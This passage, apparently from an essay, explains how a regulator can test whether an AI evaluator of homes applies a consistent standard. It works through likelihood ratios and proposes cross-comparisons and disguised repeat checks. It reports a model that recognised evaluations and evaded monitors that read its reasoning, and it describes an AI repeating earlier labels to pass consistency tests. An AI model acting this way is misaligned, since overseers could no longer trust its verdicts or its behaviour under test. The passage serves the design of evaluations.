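Failing the checks is much more informative than passing them. Suppose an AI that applies a steady standard, right or wrong, contradicts itself on 1 per cent of renamed homes, and an AI with a muddled standard does so on 20 per cent. If the AI being tested doesn't contradict itself on any of 50 homes, the result favours a steady standard over a muddled one by about 42,000 to 1, but it doesn't favour the right standard over the reversed one. If the AI contradicts itself on 10 of the 50, the result favours a muddled standard by about 2 billion to 1, and the regulator can stop relying on its verdicts about K, whichever standard it claims to apply.

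### When the AI recognises the test

These calculations assume that the AI behaves the same way whether or not someone is testing it, which is becoming harder to assume. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (November 2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, quotes OpenAI's report that its model GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing it was under evaluation and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. An AI that recognises a renamed copy of home 12 can repeat its earlier label, even if it would have labelled a real home with the same features differently.

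Questioning copies of an AI separately is also less effective than questioning human suspects separately. Burglars who have agreed on a false alibi tend to give different answers about details they forgot to discuss, but copies of an AI are likely to invent the same details without discussing them. When Andrews and Sarkar put each question to their main model five times, 95 per cent of the answers were identical every time.

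The regulator should therefore ask the copies different questions whose answers must be consistent with each other. One copy could compare home 12 with home 31, another home 31 with home 54, and a third home 54 with home 12, with no copy shown the others' comparisons. The regulator could also hide checks in routine work, for instance by adding a disguised version of home 12 to the ordinary monthly reports six months later. However, an AI with a simple false rule, such as ranking homes by the hum of their boilers, would pass all of these tests without lying.
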